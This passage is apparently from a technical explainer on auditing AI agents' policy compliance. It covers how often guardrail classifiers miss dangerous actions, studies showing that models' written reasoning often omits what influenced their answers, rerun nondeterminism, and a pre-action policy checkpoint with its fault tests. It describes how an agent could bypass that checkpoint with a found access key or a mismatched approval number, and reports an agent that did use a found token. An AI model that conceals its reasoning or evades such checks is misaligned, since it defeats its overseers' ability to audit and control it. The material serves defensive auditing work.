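In one test, auto mode allowed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. About 55% of the actions it blocked should have been blocked, but so should about 56% of the actions it allowed, so whether auto mode blocked an action gave almost no information about whether it should have. The test used an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks designed to be difficult, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work.

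Many misses occurred because the classifier never examined the action. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached it, and BestHub's percentages imply that 51 of the 115 misses were among the other 93. Auto mode allows some actions automatically, including edits to files inside the project. An auditor who finds no alert therefore needs to know whether the detector examined the action.

A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) tests a guardrail on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions. The default setting blocked 277 attacks and no legitimate actions, while the strictest blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate actions. The three attacks that the default setting missed were ambiguous in context, such as sending data to an address that plausibly belonged to a validation service.

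Applying these rates to the same imaginary month of 100,000 calls, 10 of them violations, gives:

| Detector | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 10 | About 1,200 | 0.8% |
| Claude Code auto mode | About 8 | About 400 | 2% |
| Parallax, strictest setting | 10 | About 36,000 | 0.03% |
| Parallax, default setting | About 10 | Between 0 and about 5,800 | Between 0.2% and 100% |

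The last row's range is so wide because no false alarms in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. All the rows are generous, since they assume that the 10 violations resemble the dangerous actions in each test. Agent-Sentry's results do not fit the table because they are for whole runs instead of calls. It stopped 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs, so it interrupted about one harmless run in twenty.

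### Failures before, during and after a run

A detector might do badly because it has too little information or because it uses that information poorly. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors separately at three stages: before a run, when only the agent's configuration exists; during the run, when part of the trace exists; and afterwards, when the trace is complete.

The pre-run test uses 1,187 configurations. Each one describes a task and lists the agent's capabilities, and the detector must flag those the task does not need. The score is F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unneeded capabilities found. Flagging every capability scores 0.601, because about 43% of them are unneeded. A scanner that combines five rules scores only slightly better, at 0.654. It finds 91% of the unneeded capabilities, but about half of its flags are wrong.

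The overall score conceals large differences between the sources of the configurations:

| Source | Flag everything | Combined scanner |
|---|---|---|
| n8n (workflow templates) | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| crewAI (agent definitions) | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| SWE-agent (coding runs) | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| MCP (tool servers) | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| Synthetic configurations | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| InjecAgent (an attack benchmark) | 0.750 | 0.961 |

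On two of the six sources, the scanner did no better than flagging everything. Its best score, on InjecAgent, is also suspect. Zhao and colleagues found that every InjecAgent configuration lists the needed tool first, so a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest gets a perfect score without using any names or permissions. A buyer who saw only the 0.961 might expect similar performance on the firm's own agents and get something closer to 0.411.

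The detectors try to predict during a run whether it will fail. They are scored by the probability that a failed run receives a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The best method averaged 0.818 on coding tasks but 0.645 on customer-service tasks. On the coding tasks, much of the signal came from the size of the run, because failed runs tended to be shorter. A model that used only size already scored 0.794 after the first quarter of each run. Such a detector can help predict failure even though a short run doesn't break any rule.

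A more complete record does not remove the difficulty. Language models were given complete traces of failed runs and asked to identify the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5, the best model in the main test, chose the right step 45% of the time. Later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50%. The tests also concerned task failures rather than policy violations, and an agent can fail at a task without violating policy or succeed by violating it.

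### Flaws in code and decisions in use

A scan of an agent's code is even weaker evidence of whether a particular decision followed policy. The 617 findings that Nian and colleagues reported in six open-source projects came from Agent Audit, a scanner that never runs the agent. According to *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), the scanner marks data from users and language models as untrusted, follows it through each function, and reports a flaw if the data can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. It also checks configuration files for exposed passwords and excessive permissions.

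The scanner seems good at finding flaws. On a benchmark with 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. But even if all 617 findings are real flaws, each one shows only that some input could cause harm. An audit question is about the input the agent actually used, and the scan's result would be the same if nobody had ever run the agent. For example, a calculator tool that will run any code it receives is dangerous, but it may have received only ordinary sums so far.

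Larger scans do not settle whether policy was followed either. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) covers 10,121 servers that offer agents a total of 90,200 tools, and reports 27,123 findings. About 31% of the findings involve chains of tools, which can be dangerous even when each tool looks harmless alone.

Zhao applies the same distinction to the document agent. Its configuration lets it email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. This shows that the agent had more access than it needed, but not whether it complied with policy in March. Similarly, a scan with no findings would not show that the agent had approval for each email.

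A code flaw can still affect an audit by casting doubt on the evidence. If a tool lets the model run arbitrary commands on the machine that stores the log, an auditor has good reason to ask whether the agent could have changed the log.

### When an alert leads to a verdict

Detectors make violations much easier to find. In the imaginary month, reviewing about 1,210 alerts at five minutes each would take about 100 hours, while reviewing all 100,000 calls at the same rate would take more than 8,000. If an alert leads the auditor to a $250 refund, and complete approval records contain no approval for it, the auditor has proved a violation and disproved the claim that every refund followed policy.

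The refund record, the rule and the approval records prove the violation, and they would prove it just as well if a customer's complaint had led the auditor to them. If the auditor cleared all 1,210 alerts, that would not show that the system followed policy all month, because the detector may have missed other violations. The auditor would still need other evidence covering the calls that were not flagged.

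Some detectors do evaluate the policy itself. If Aegis blocks refunds above $100 that have no approval number, it is checking policy, even if it is sold as a threat scanner. *AIRGuard* (2026), which checks whether an agent has the authority to act, provides evidence that this approach can work better than looking for suspicious behaviour. With GPT-5.4-mini, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 18.7% and 22.0% for two other defences. It can catch attacks in which each action looks plausible for the task.

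A policy check on a structural rule is only as reliable as the fields it reads, and if the rule is semantic, the check's errors of judgement have to be measured too. Claude Code's classifier is partly a policy check of this kind, since organisations can write their own rules for it and it is meant to determine what the user authorised. Its 17% miss rate shows how difficult that judgement can be.

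The check must also cover the action in question. Aegis examines calls that pass through the software it is connected to, and Yuan and colleagues state that it does not protect against calls made by another route. If the shop's agent can reach the payment company directly, it could issue any number of unapproved refunds in a month without triggering an alert from Aegis.

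## Can a record show why the system decided as it did?

Some policies depend on the reasons for an action as well as the action itself. A hospital may let staff use patient records only for treatment, a lender may forbid its model from considering a protected trait such as race or sex, and a support desk may require its agent to escalate when in doubt. Two loan refusals can look identical in the log even though the applicant's sex influenced only one. Garg and colleagues would mark such conditions as subjective and leave them to a person, who needs evidence to judge them. An organisation can give that person the model's written reasoning, the results of rerunning the model, or the pattern of the agent's behaviour.

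### Does the written reasoning name what drove the answer?

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the harness logs this reasoning, it looks like an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it sampled treated chain of thought as a way to interpret a model.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint that pointed to one answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be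 longer, so an auditor can't treat length as a sign of completeness. When training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it on other models.

Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and a judging model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

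| Hint added to the question | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

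An auditor can't apply one of these rates directly to a lender's model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the higher-scoring test had more explicit hints and a more lenient judge, and that the model may have changed. Even on the same runs, a different judging method raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The tests also used hints about the answers to exam questions, which are not much like an applicant's sex in a lending decision.

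The rate at which real influences appear in the reasoning still matters, because it determines how much an auditor can learn when a factor is missing. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that sex influenced a refusal, and sex doesn't appear in the reasoning. If real influences appear 75% of the time, and sex never appears when it had no influence, the probability that it influenced the refusal falls to 20%. If real influences appear only 25% of the time, the probability falls only to 43%.

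Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which researchers changed something in a task and asked a second model to judge, from the reasoning alone, whether the change had influenced the answer. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and more often empty. In two of the tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions, it revealed less even when the reasoning was the same length. The change shifted the model's answers, but the reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale". Similarly, a lender's auditor might read a loan refusal that cites income and debts but never mentions the applicant's sex, even though sex influenced the decision.

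*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways in which readable reasoning can mislead. The reasoning may justify an answer the model had already reached. The model may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. The text may also carry hidden information in its choice of words, though OpenAI has not seen this in GPT-6 Astra. Each problem requires a different test, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

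A model can write sensible reasoning steps that did not affect its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured which written steps affected a model's answer in 100 examples. Adding a cue that suggested an answer sharply reduced the number of steps that had an effect, even where the model would have given the same answer without the cue. The problem also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for pairs of ordinary questions that contradict each other, where a model gives the same answer to both but justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason did better, but their written reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

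A record's value as evidence also depends on whether the organisation keeps the model's reasoning or only its final answers. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A log of final answers alone would have missed most of this evidence. Customers may also receive only a summary of the reasoning, and sometimes not even that. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

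### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments count written reasoning as unfaithful when it is only incomplete, since no short text can describe everything a model computes. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that the experiments classed as unfaithful was faithful by other tests. This is a reasonable defence of the reasoning, but it doesn't help much with a rule against weighing sex, because an incomplete account may leave out that sex was a factor.

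METR, which evaluates AI models, makes a stronger reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests thinking of the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps with tasks requiring memory or planning. The reasoning need not record every influence to reveal a complicated scheme. METR also reports that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found reasoning to be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

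How far this helps an auditor depends on the decision. A model that planned a fraud across twenty transactions might well have had to write the plan down, but a model could probably refuse a loan without writing anything, because that takes a single judgement on a short form. Models can also do more without writing than they used to. The AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of the maths problems that models could solve without written reasoning, expressed as a length of time. GPT-6 Astra scored 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6, although the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

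Some explanations can be tested instead of taken on trust. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asks a second model to predict how the first will answer altered versions of a question, with and without the first model's explanation. The gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation reveals about the first model's behaviour:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checks whether it does. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. If a lender's model writes that it would have approved a loan with a higher income, the lender could check this by raising the income and running the model again.

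### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Running the model again on the same application may produce a different decision. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and the server usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An operator can fix the random seed, which makes the picks repeatable, or set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the server take the most probable token each time.

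Outputs can still differ. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and that the batch's size and shape can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can affect the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ. An applicant's result could therefore depend on which other requests the server was processing at the time.

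*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests at temperature zero in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between identical runs. It also notes that a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its outputs to help customers notice such changes, but the fingerprint is useful only if someone logged it at the time.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab introduced calculations that give the same result whatever else is in the batch, but they are slow on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that the server's total output fell by 56% when one request out of eleven required them, and suggests that this is why they were used mostly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* gets repeatable results with less slowdown by padding batches to a fixed shape. *Vosti* (2026) warns that the whole system has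 to be deterministic, because repeatable arithmetic doesn't help if the server's scheduler or memory supplies a different input.

Suppose a lender had used such a system and kept the model, the seed, the settings and the full input, including anything that tools returned. A rerun should then reproduce the refusal exactly. If it did not, the auditor would know that something in the record was wrong or missing. But an exact match would not explain why the system refused.

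### A loan refused in 62 of 100 reruns

To look for a cause, an auditor can change the protected trait and leave everything else alone. Suppose the model declines the original application in 62 of 100 reruns, and the altered one in 48 of 100. The gap is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.070, or about 7 points

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from just above 0 to about 28 points. If the trait had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in twenty. This suggests that the trait matters, but an auditor who tested five traits would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one such gap by luck. Reruns are easy, so the obvious next step is to do more of them. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 10 to 18 points, and it would be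 hard to argue that the trait made no difference to how the model treats this application.

The applicant, however, wants to know about one refusal. Even if the two refusal rates were exactly 62% and 48%, they would not show whether the trait caused it. Imagine pairing each of 100 original runs with the run that would have happened if only the trait had been different. The original runs contain 62 refusals and the altered runs contain 48, so at least 14 refusals must have turned into approvals. As many as 52 could have, because the altered runs contain 52 approvals. The probability that this refusal depended on the trait is between 14/62 and 52/62, or 23% and 84%. More reruns would not narrow that range, because they only measure the two rates more precisely.

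Reusing the original seed to produce the actual pair doesn't reliably solve this, because changing any word alters the probabilities that the seed is applied to. A reversal might therefore have little to do with the trait. The auditor would at least have to check that trivial edits, such as moving a comma, don't also reverse the decision.

Whether a gap in the model's decisions shows a violation depends on what the policy forbids. A well-measured gap contradicts a claim of compliance if the policy bars decisions from varying with the trait. If the policy bars the trait from playing any part in an individual refusal, the gap cannot settle whether this refusal complied. Finding no gap would not settle compliance either, because the model might infer the applicant's sex from a first name or a job history that the auditor left unchanged. The test also assumes that the lender still has the model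 version that made the decision.

The reruns do give some evidence of doubt, since a model that declines the same application 62 times and approves it 38 times is close to undecided. If the lender's policy defines doubt as disagreement between reruns, the agent should have escalated this case. If the policy only says "when in doubt", someone has to decide whether such disagreement counts as doubt.

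### Inferring purpose from behaviour

An auditor can also ask what purpose would explain the agent's actions. Tschantz, Datta and Wing give the best-developed account of this in their work on hospital privacy, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). They argue that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

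In their example, a physician takes a patient's X-ray and sends it to a private practice that the physician owns. Hospital rules allow this only for treatment, and the auditor suspects that the motive was profit. The auditor builds a model of the situation, known as a Markov decision process:

m = ⟨S, A, t, r, γ⟩

S is the set of situations the physician can be in, A is the set of available actions, and t gives the probability of each outcome. The reward r measures how well an action serves the purpose, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. In the example, a diagnosis has a reward of 12. An X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the physician has to send it to the practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time.

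With γ = 0.9, if the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12 and sending it away first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. A physician planning purely for treatment wouldn't send it, so the referral breaks the rule. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and doing nothing is worth 0, so a physician planning for treatment would send it, as would one planning for profit. Both physicians would leave the same log, so the auditor can't tell which one wrote it.

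In general, let L be the set of all behaviours that could have produced the log, and B(p) the set of behaviours that an ideal planner for purpose p might show. The auditor checks whether the two sets have anything in common:

| Rule | L and B(p) have nothing in common | L and B(p) overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment (p = treatment) | Contradicted | Undecidable |
| Not for profit (p = profit) | Supported | Undecidable |

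A log can therefore rule a purpose out, but it cannot confirm one when several fit. This makes compliance with "not for" rules easier to show from a log than compliance with "only for" rules. In an earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), the same researchers write that an auditor "can never be sure of the purposes behind an action". They consider this a minor problem, since a physician whose behaviour fits the treatment plan is at least doing the right things. That is reasonable when the rule exists to protect the patient's care, but less convincing for a ban on weighing a protected trait, because such a ban restricts the reasons for a decision.

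Missing fields further limit what the auditor can prove. If the log shows the referral but not whether the X-ray was clear, L contains both versions of events, and the auditor can no longer prove even the obvious violation. L must also include versions with actions the log might have omitted. Otherwise, an unlogged referral could make a "not for profit" claim look supported.

The method assumes that whoever acted planned well. A physician who sent a clear X-ray away by mistake would count as a violator. So would an AI agent that opened a patient's file twice because its first request timed out, unless the auditor's model allowed for failed requests. Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people about the word "purpose" and found that the planning account matched their answers much better than an earlier definition, under which an action is for any purpose it furthers. The survey supports the definition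 but doesn't show that real agents plan efficiently. Their later *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* extends the account from actions to the use of information, which matters for an agent that reads a file and then acts on what it learned.

### What did the approver understand?

Organisations often deal with doubts about an agent's reasons by having a person approve the action. The approval record shows that somebody using a certain account clicked a button at a certain time. That is enough to check a rule like P-7, which requires only that a signed-in person approved the right grant before the email was sent, but not a rule that the approver must have understood the email or agreed with the reasons for it.

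People do approve actions they should refuse, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands they saw. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) showed participants permission requests for actions that went beyond the agent's task. People in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238, or 40%. The approval rate was 46% with an automatic mode and 67% among people who had written their own permission policies. The last group saw only the actions their policies referred to them, so the comparison doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless.

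Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the problem grows over time, because supervising a system wears down the skills needed to supervise it.

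The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. A compliance officer who reviews three emails a day may deserve more trust than a tester who clicks through hundreds of requests, but both would leave the same approval record.

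A better-designed approval leaves more evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having people form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, requiring a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment in which deciding first reduced overreliance, although people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. An approver can also paste the same reason into every form, and the paper warns that extra fields become "ceremony" if people fill them in and nobody checks them.

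Checking a sample of approvals shows how careful an approver usually is, but like rerunning the loan application, it doesn't show what happened in a particular case. The record of a single approval is better evidence that the approver didn't understand what they approved than that they did. If a 40-page attachment was on the screen for only two seconds before the click, the approver did not read it there. An hour on the screen wouldn't show that they read it, because they may have been away from their desk.

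## What is gained by checking the policy and writing the record before the action?

Several of the gaps described so far arise because the check comes after the action. The shop learns that its refund log has no field for an approver only when an auditor asks for the approvals, long after the agent has paid the refunds. A policy decision point checks each tool call before the agent makes it. The agent's software must submit the call to the decision point, which saves a record of its decision before returning it.

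### One refund at the checkpoint

Shaw describes the sequence in a product called Oathpost. Suppose the shop installs it, and the agent asks to refund $250. A client library wrapped around the refund tool holds the call and sends its details to the decision point, which then works through seven steps:

1. It confirms that it and its policy engine have loaded the same version of the policy.
2. It reads running counts, such as how often the agent has repeated this call.
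3. It looks up the tool and the target of the call in a registry.
4. It evaluates the policy in two separate engines, which must agree on the result of every rule.
5. It checks grants, approvals, the remaining budget, and any "kill switch" that an operator has used to stop the agent.
6. It adds a record of the decision to a hash chain and waits for the database to save it.
7. It answers: allow, deny, or ask a person first.

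The record holds the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier for the call. If the decision point cannot both check the policy and write this record, it normally returns an error instead of a decision.

The client library then has to act without an answer. It refuses the call if the shop has set it to fail closed. If the shop has set it to fail open, it lets the call run and saves a "gap marker", a note that the call ran without a decision. Failing closed prevents unchecked calls but stops the work, which a shop might accept for refunds but not for looking up delivery dates. Oathpost fails open by default, so a shop that never changed the setting would keep paying unchecked refunds during an outage.

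Under another setting, meant for trying out a policy, the decision point records that the policy would deny the call but lets it run anyway. The record then contains both the policy's decision, "deny", and the effective decision, "allow". An auditor who reads only the first could wrongly conclude that the decision point blocked the refund.

### Which questions can the record answer?

Checking the policy before the action reveals missing fields early. If the shop has nowhere to store approvals, the decision point will find no approval for the first $250 refund, and the shop will learn of the problem that day. Naming the policy version in every record also shows whether the old $100 threshold or the new $50 one applied to each of the 700 refunds between those amounts, as long as the shop has kept the text of both versions.

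In *Brain API*, Alexander Chernov compares a record of this kind, a "decision artifact", with an ordinary log. The ordinary log comes from a checker that admits or rejects changes to Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Chernov asks which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone, without rerunning the software or looking up the policies:

| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
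|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which service or tool handled it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an option that complied? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor rederive the decision and check it? | Yes | No |

The artifact contains answers to an average of 6.0 of the 6 questions, and the log to 2.0. But Chernov chose the questions, and half of them concern a choice among options. The Kubernetes checker receives one proposal at a time, so its log has no options to describe. The same is true when a shop's agent asks to pay one refund. Without those three questions, the artifact answers three and the log two.

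None of the six questions covers which policy version applied or who gave approval, the facts missing from the earlier examples. Chernov's prototype records the version only in the text that explains a rejection. The comparison also covers just ten decisions, and the log comes from infrastructure software, not from an agent.

The last question is the most useful for an audit, and Chernov rederived all ten decisions. The test confirmed that the system had chosen the highest-scoring option among those the artifact listed as passing the policy. It would not have caught an option that passed by mistake. To do that, an auditor has to reapply the policy to the original input, which requires a record of both the input and the policy version.

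### Does the record survive a failure?

A database can confirm that it has saved a record and then crash before the record reaches the disk. The hash chain would not reveal the loss, since the missing records would be the newest ones. Shaw tested whether this happens to Oathpost by killing, freezing, slowing or cutting off the components the decision point relies on, by filling its storage, and by killing the decision point itself.

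Shaw tested 13 types of fault and a condition with no fault five times each, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Each run sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, usually with the fault active from the 20th second to the 40th. The test client kept its own list of every answer, and a separate program later compared that list with the chain.

| What the client received | Requests |
|---|---|
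| A decision | 125,112 |
| An error and no decision | 29,166 |
| No answer | 1,668 |

All 125,112 decisions were in the chain exactly once, and the chain held no record of a request that nobody had sent. Shaw then repeated the database crash in five more runs with a weaker setting, under which the database confirms a save before writing it to disk. The crash erased 7 decisions that the client had already received, at least one in every run, yet every chain still passed verification. The comparison program could therefore detect a loss. An auditor should also ask how the database was configured, since the crash erased decisions only under the weaker setting.

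Zero in 125,112 trials is weaker evidence than it appears, because records are at risk mainly in the fraction of a second around a fault, and Shaw produced most faults only five times. Shaw also built both the product and the program that checked it, and did not test a power failure or a case where the policy blocked a call during a fault.

### Why "recorded" does not mean "ran"

The faults did produce misleading records of another kind. For 287 of the 1,668 requests that got no answer, the decision point had saved its decision to the chain, but the client never received it. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, reached the client more than two seconds after the request. Oathpost's client library waits only two seconds, so it would already have timed out. If it was set to fail closed, the refund would not have run, yet the chain could show that the decision point allowed it.

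An auditor who counted every "allow" as a refund would therefore count too many, and would need the payment company's records to find out which refunds were completed. It is safer to infer an "allow" from a refund, because when the library is set to fail closed, a refund that goes through the checkpoint cannot run without a recorded "allow". If the payment company lists a refund without one, either the refund bypassed the checkpoint or someone removed the record.

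Shaw tested this with the real client library in 17,810 calls. The database, the decision point or the store of running counts crashed in most of the runs. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow". Every fail-open call that ran left either a decision or a gap marker, and 65 left both, because the library gave up waiting and ran the call while the decision point was still working. Anyone who counted checked and unchecked calls separately would count those 65 twice. Shaw suggests sending the client's deadline with each request and linking each gap marker to the decision it replaced, but has not tested either fix.

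### What does waiting for the record cost?

At low load, saving the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds the server spent on each decision, or about 45%. Each customer organisation has a single chain, which accepts one record at a time. Across five repetitions, one organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Everything ran on one laptop, so a production system would give different figures.

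This limit would not affect the shop, because at 58.5 decisions a second its 10,000 monthly refunds would take about three minutes. A company with thousands of busy agents might reach the limit. Separate chains do not wait for each other, and four organisations together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

Each record occupied the chain for 13 milliseconds, of which writing to disk took only about 2.5. Much of the rest went on messages between the decision point and the database, so the distance between them affects speed. Shaw estimates that adding 3 milliseconds to each exchange would roughly halve the maximum rate. A system that doesn't wait for the record to be saved is much faster, but it can't guarantee that a saved record exists before the action. Shaw cites a prototype by Beshane that handled 27,193 requests a second when it held records in memory and about 242 when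 it saved each one to disk.

The tool-call firewall Aegis also checks calls before they run. Nian and colleagues report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. Users would hardly notice this delay, because a language model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The delay includes extracting the text, sending it over the network, classifying it and evaluating the policy. Nian and colleagues do not mention waiting for a record to be saved, so their figures are not comparable with Shaw's.

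Aegis signs its records and links them in a hash chain. Each record contains the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. The output gives an auditor some evidence that the call ran, which a record of the decision alone would not. The records identify the component that made the call but not everyone who delegated the task to it.

### What can still get past the checkpoint?

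Shaw assumes that every call goes through the decision point. But if the shop's agent can run commands and finds the payment company's access key on its machine, it can pay a refund without a policy check, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token it had found. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the key only to software behind the decision point. An auditor can test whether this worked by matching the payment company's refunds to the recorded decisions. Shaw also points to guardscope, a project that uses operating system records to classify an agent's actions as checked, bypassed or prevented.

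The decision point also relies on the information it receives. The amount in a refund call is fairly trustworthy, because the tool will pay whatever amount the call contains. A label such as "purpose: treatment" is weaker evidence if the agent wrote it. An agent could also attach the number of an approval that a manager gave for a different refund, so the decision point should look up the approval and check which refund it covers.

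For a semantic rule such as "discloses no identifying information", the decision point can ask a person or a classifier whether an email complies and record the answer. The record would then show that one of them approved the email before the agent sent it, but the approval could still be wrong.

A rule that a machine can check may still not match what the organisation meant. If the shop's managers wanted two $60 refunds on one order to need their approval, but the rule checks each refund separately, the decision point correctly allows both without their approval. The records then prove compliance with a rule that does not give the managers the control they wanted.

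Translating a policy for a machine introduces new errors. Chernov's prototype could at first express only 3 of 49 real Kubernetes policies, because most of them apply to every item in a collection and the prototype's rules could compare only single values. An extension raised the number of policies it could express to 28. The prototype then gave the wrong verdict in 5 of 42 test cases because its rules could not represent exemptions properly. After another change, it agreed with the published answers in all 42.

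A more serious error appeared when Chernov tried policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, but the prototype allowed any request that no rule forbade. It would have let people open files they had no permission to see and recorded each decision as allowed. Oathpost's two engines would not reliably catch such a mistake, since both could apply the same faulty translation. Test cases with published answers had exposed the problem with exemptions, but Chernov noticed the Cedar error before testing any requests. A shop could create its own test cases by having its managers agree on the right answers for a set of sample refunds before anyone writes the rule in code.

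Rules that are sensible separately can conflict. In one of Chernov's examples, a bank requires its software to process European personal data in Europe and to use a highly trusted service for sensitive financial data. The only such service is in the United States, so the software cannot process a dataset that falls under both rules without breaking one of them. The bank may discover this only when a request fails.

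### Committing to a rule without revealing it

Shaw's guarantee depends on an honest operator. Someone who controls the database could delete the newest records before a signed checkpoint covers them, and in Shaw's exports up to several hundred records at a time were not yet covered. A regulator may want evidence that does not rely on the operator's honesty, but the operator may have good reason to keep its rule secret. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, tax evaders could avoid showing them.

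*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes cryptographic tools for this situation. The goal is "procedural regularity", which means that the authority applied the same rule to everyone, fixed the rule before it knew whom the decisions would affect, and can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs. If a decision includes a random choice, nobody with an interest in the result may control that choice.

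The condition about randomness applies to language models. The lender's model in the earlier example refused the same application in 62 of 100 runs. A lender that wanted to reject this applicant could keep running the model until it refused, which would take fewer than two runs on average. If the lender kept only the last run, the record would look normal. Kroll and colleagues warn that a computer can try thousands of outcomes in minutes, so the system has to be designed to show that nobody reran it to get the outcome they wanted.

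One of the tools is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The authority combines a message m with a random number r and publishes the result:

c = Commit(m; r)

Nobody can work out the message from a cryptographic commitment, and the authority that made the commitment cannot later open it to reveal a different message. The other main tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Together, these tools let an authority prove that it followed a rule it has never disclosed.

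Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, analyse a protocol by Kroll that puts these tools together. Let y be the secret part of the rule, such as the income above which a tax return gets extra scrutiny. Let x be the taxpayer's return, and let f be the procedure that turns x and y into a result z. In outline, the protocol runs as follows:

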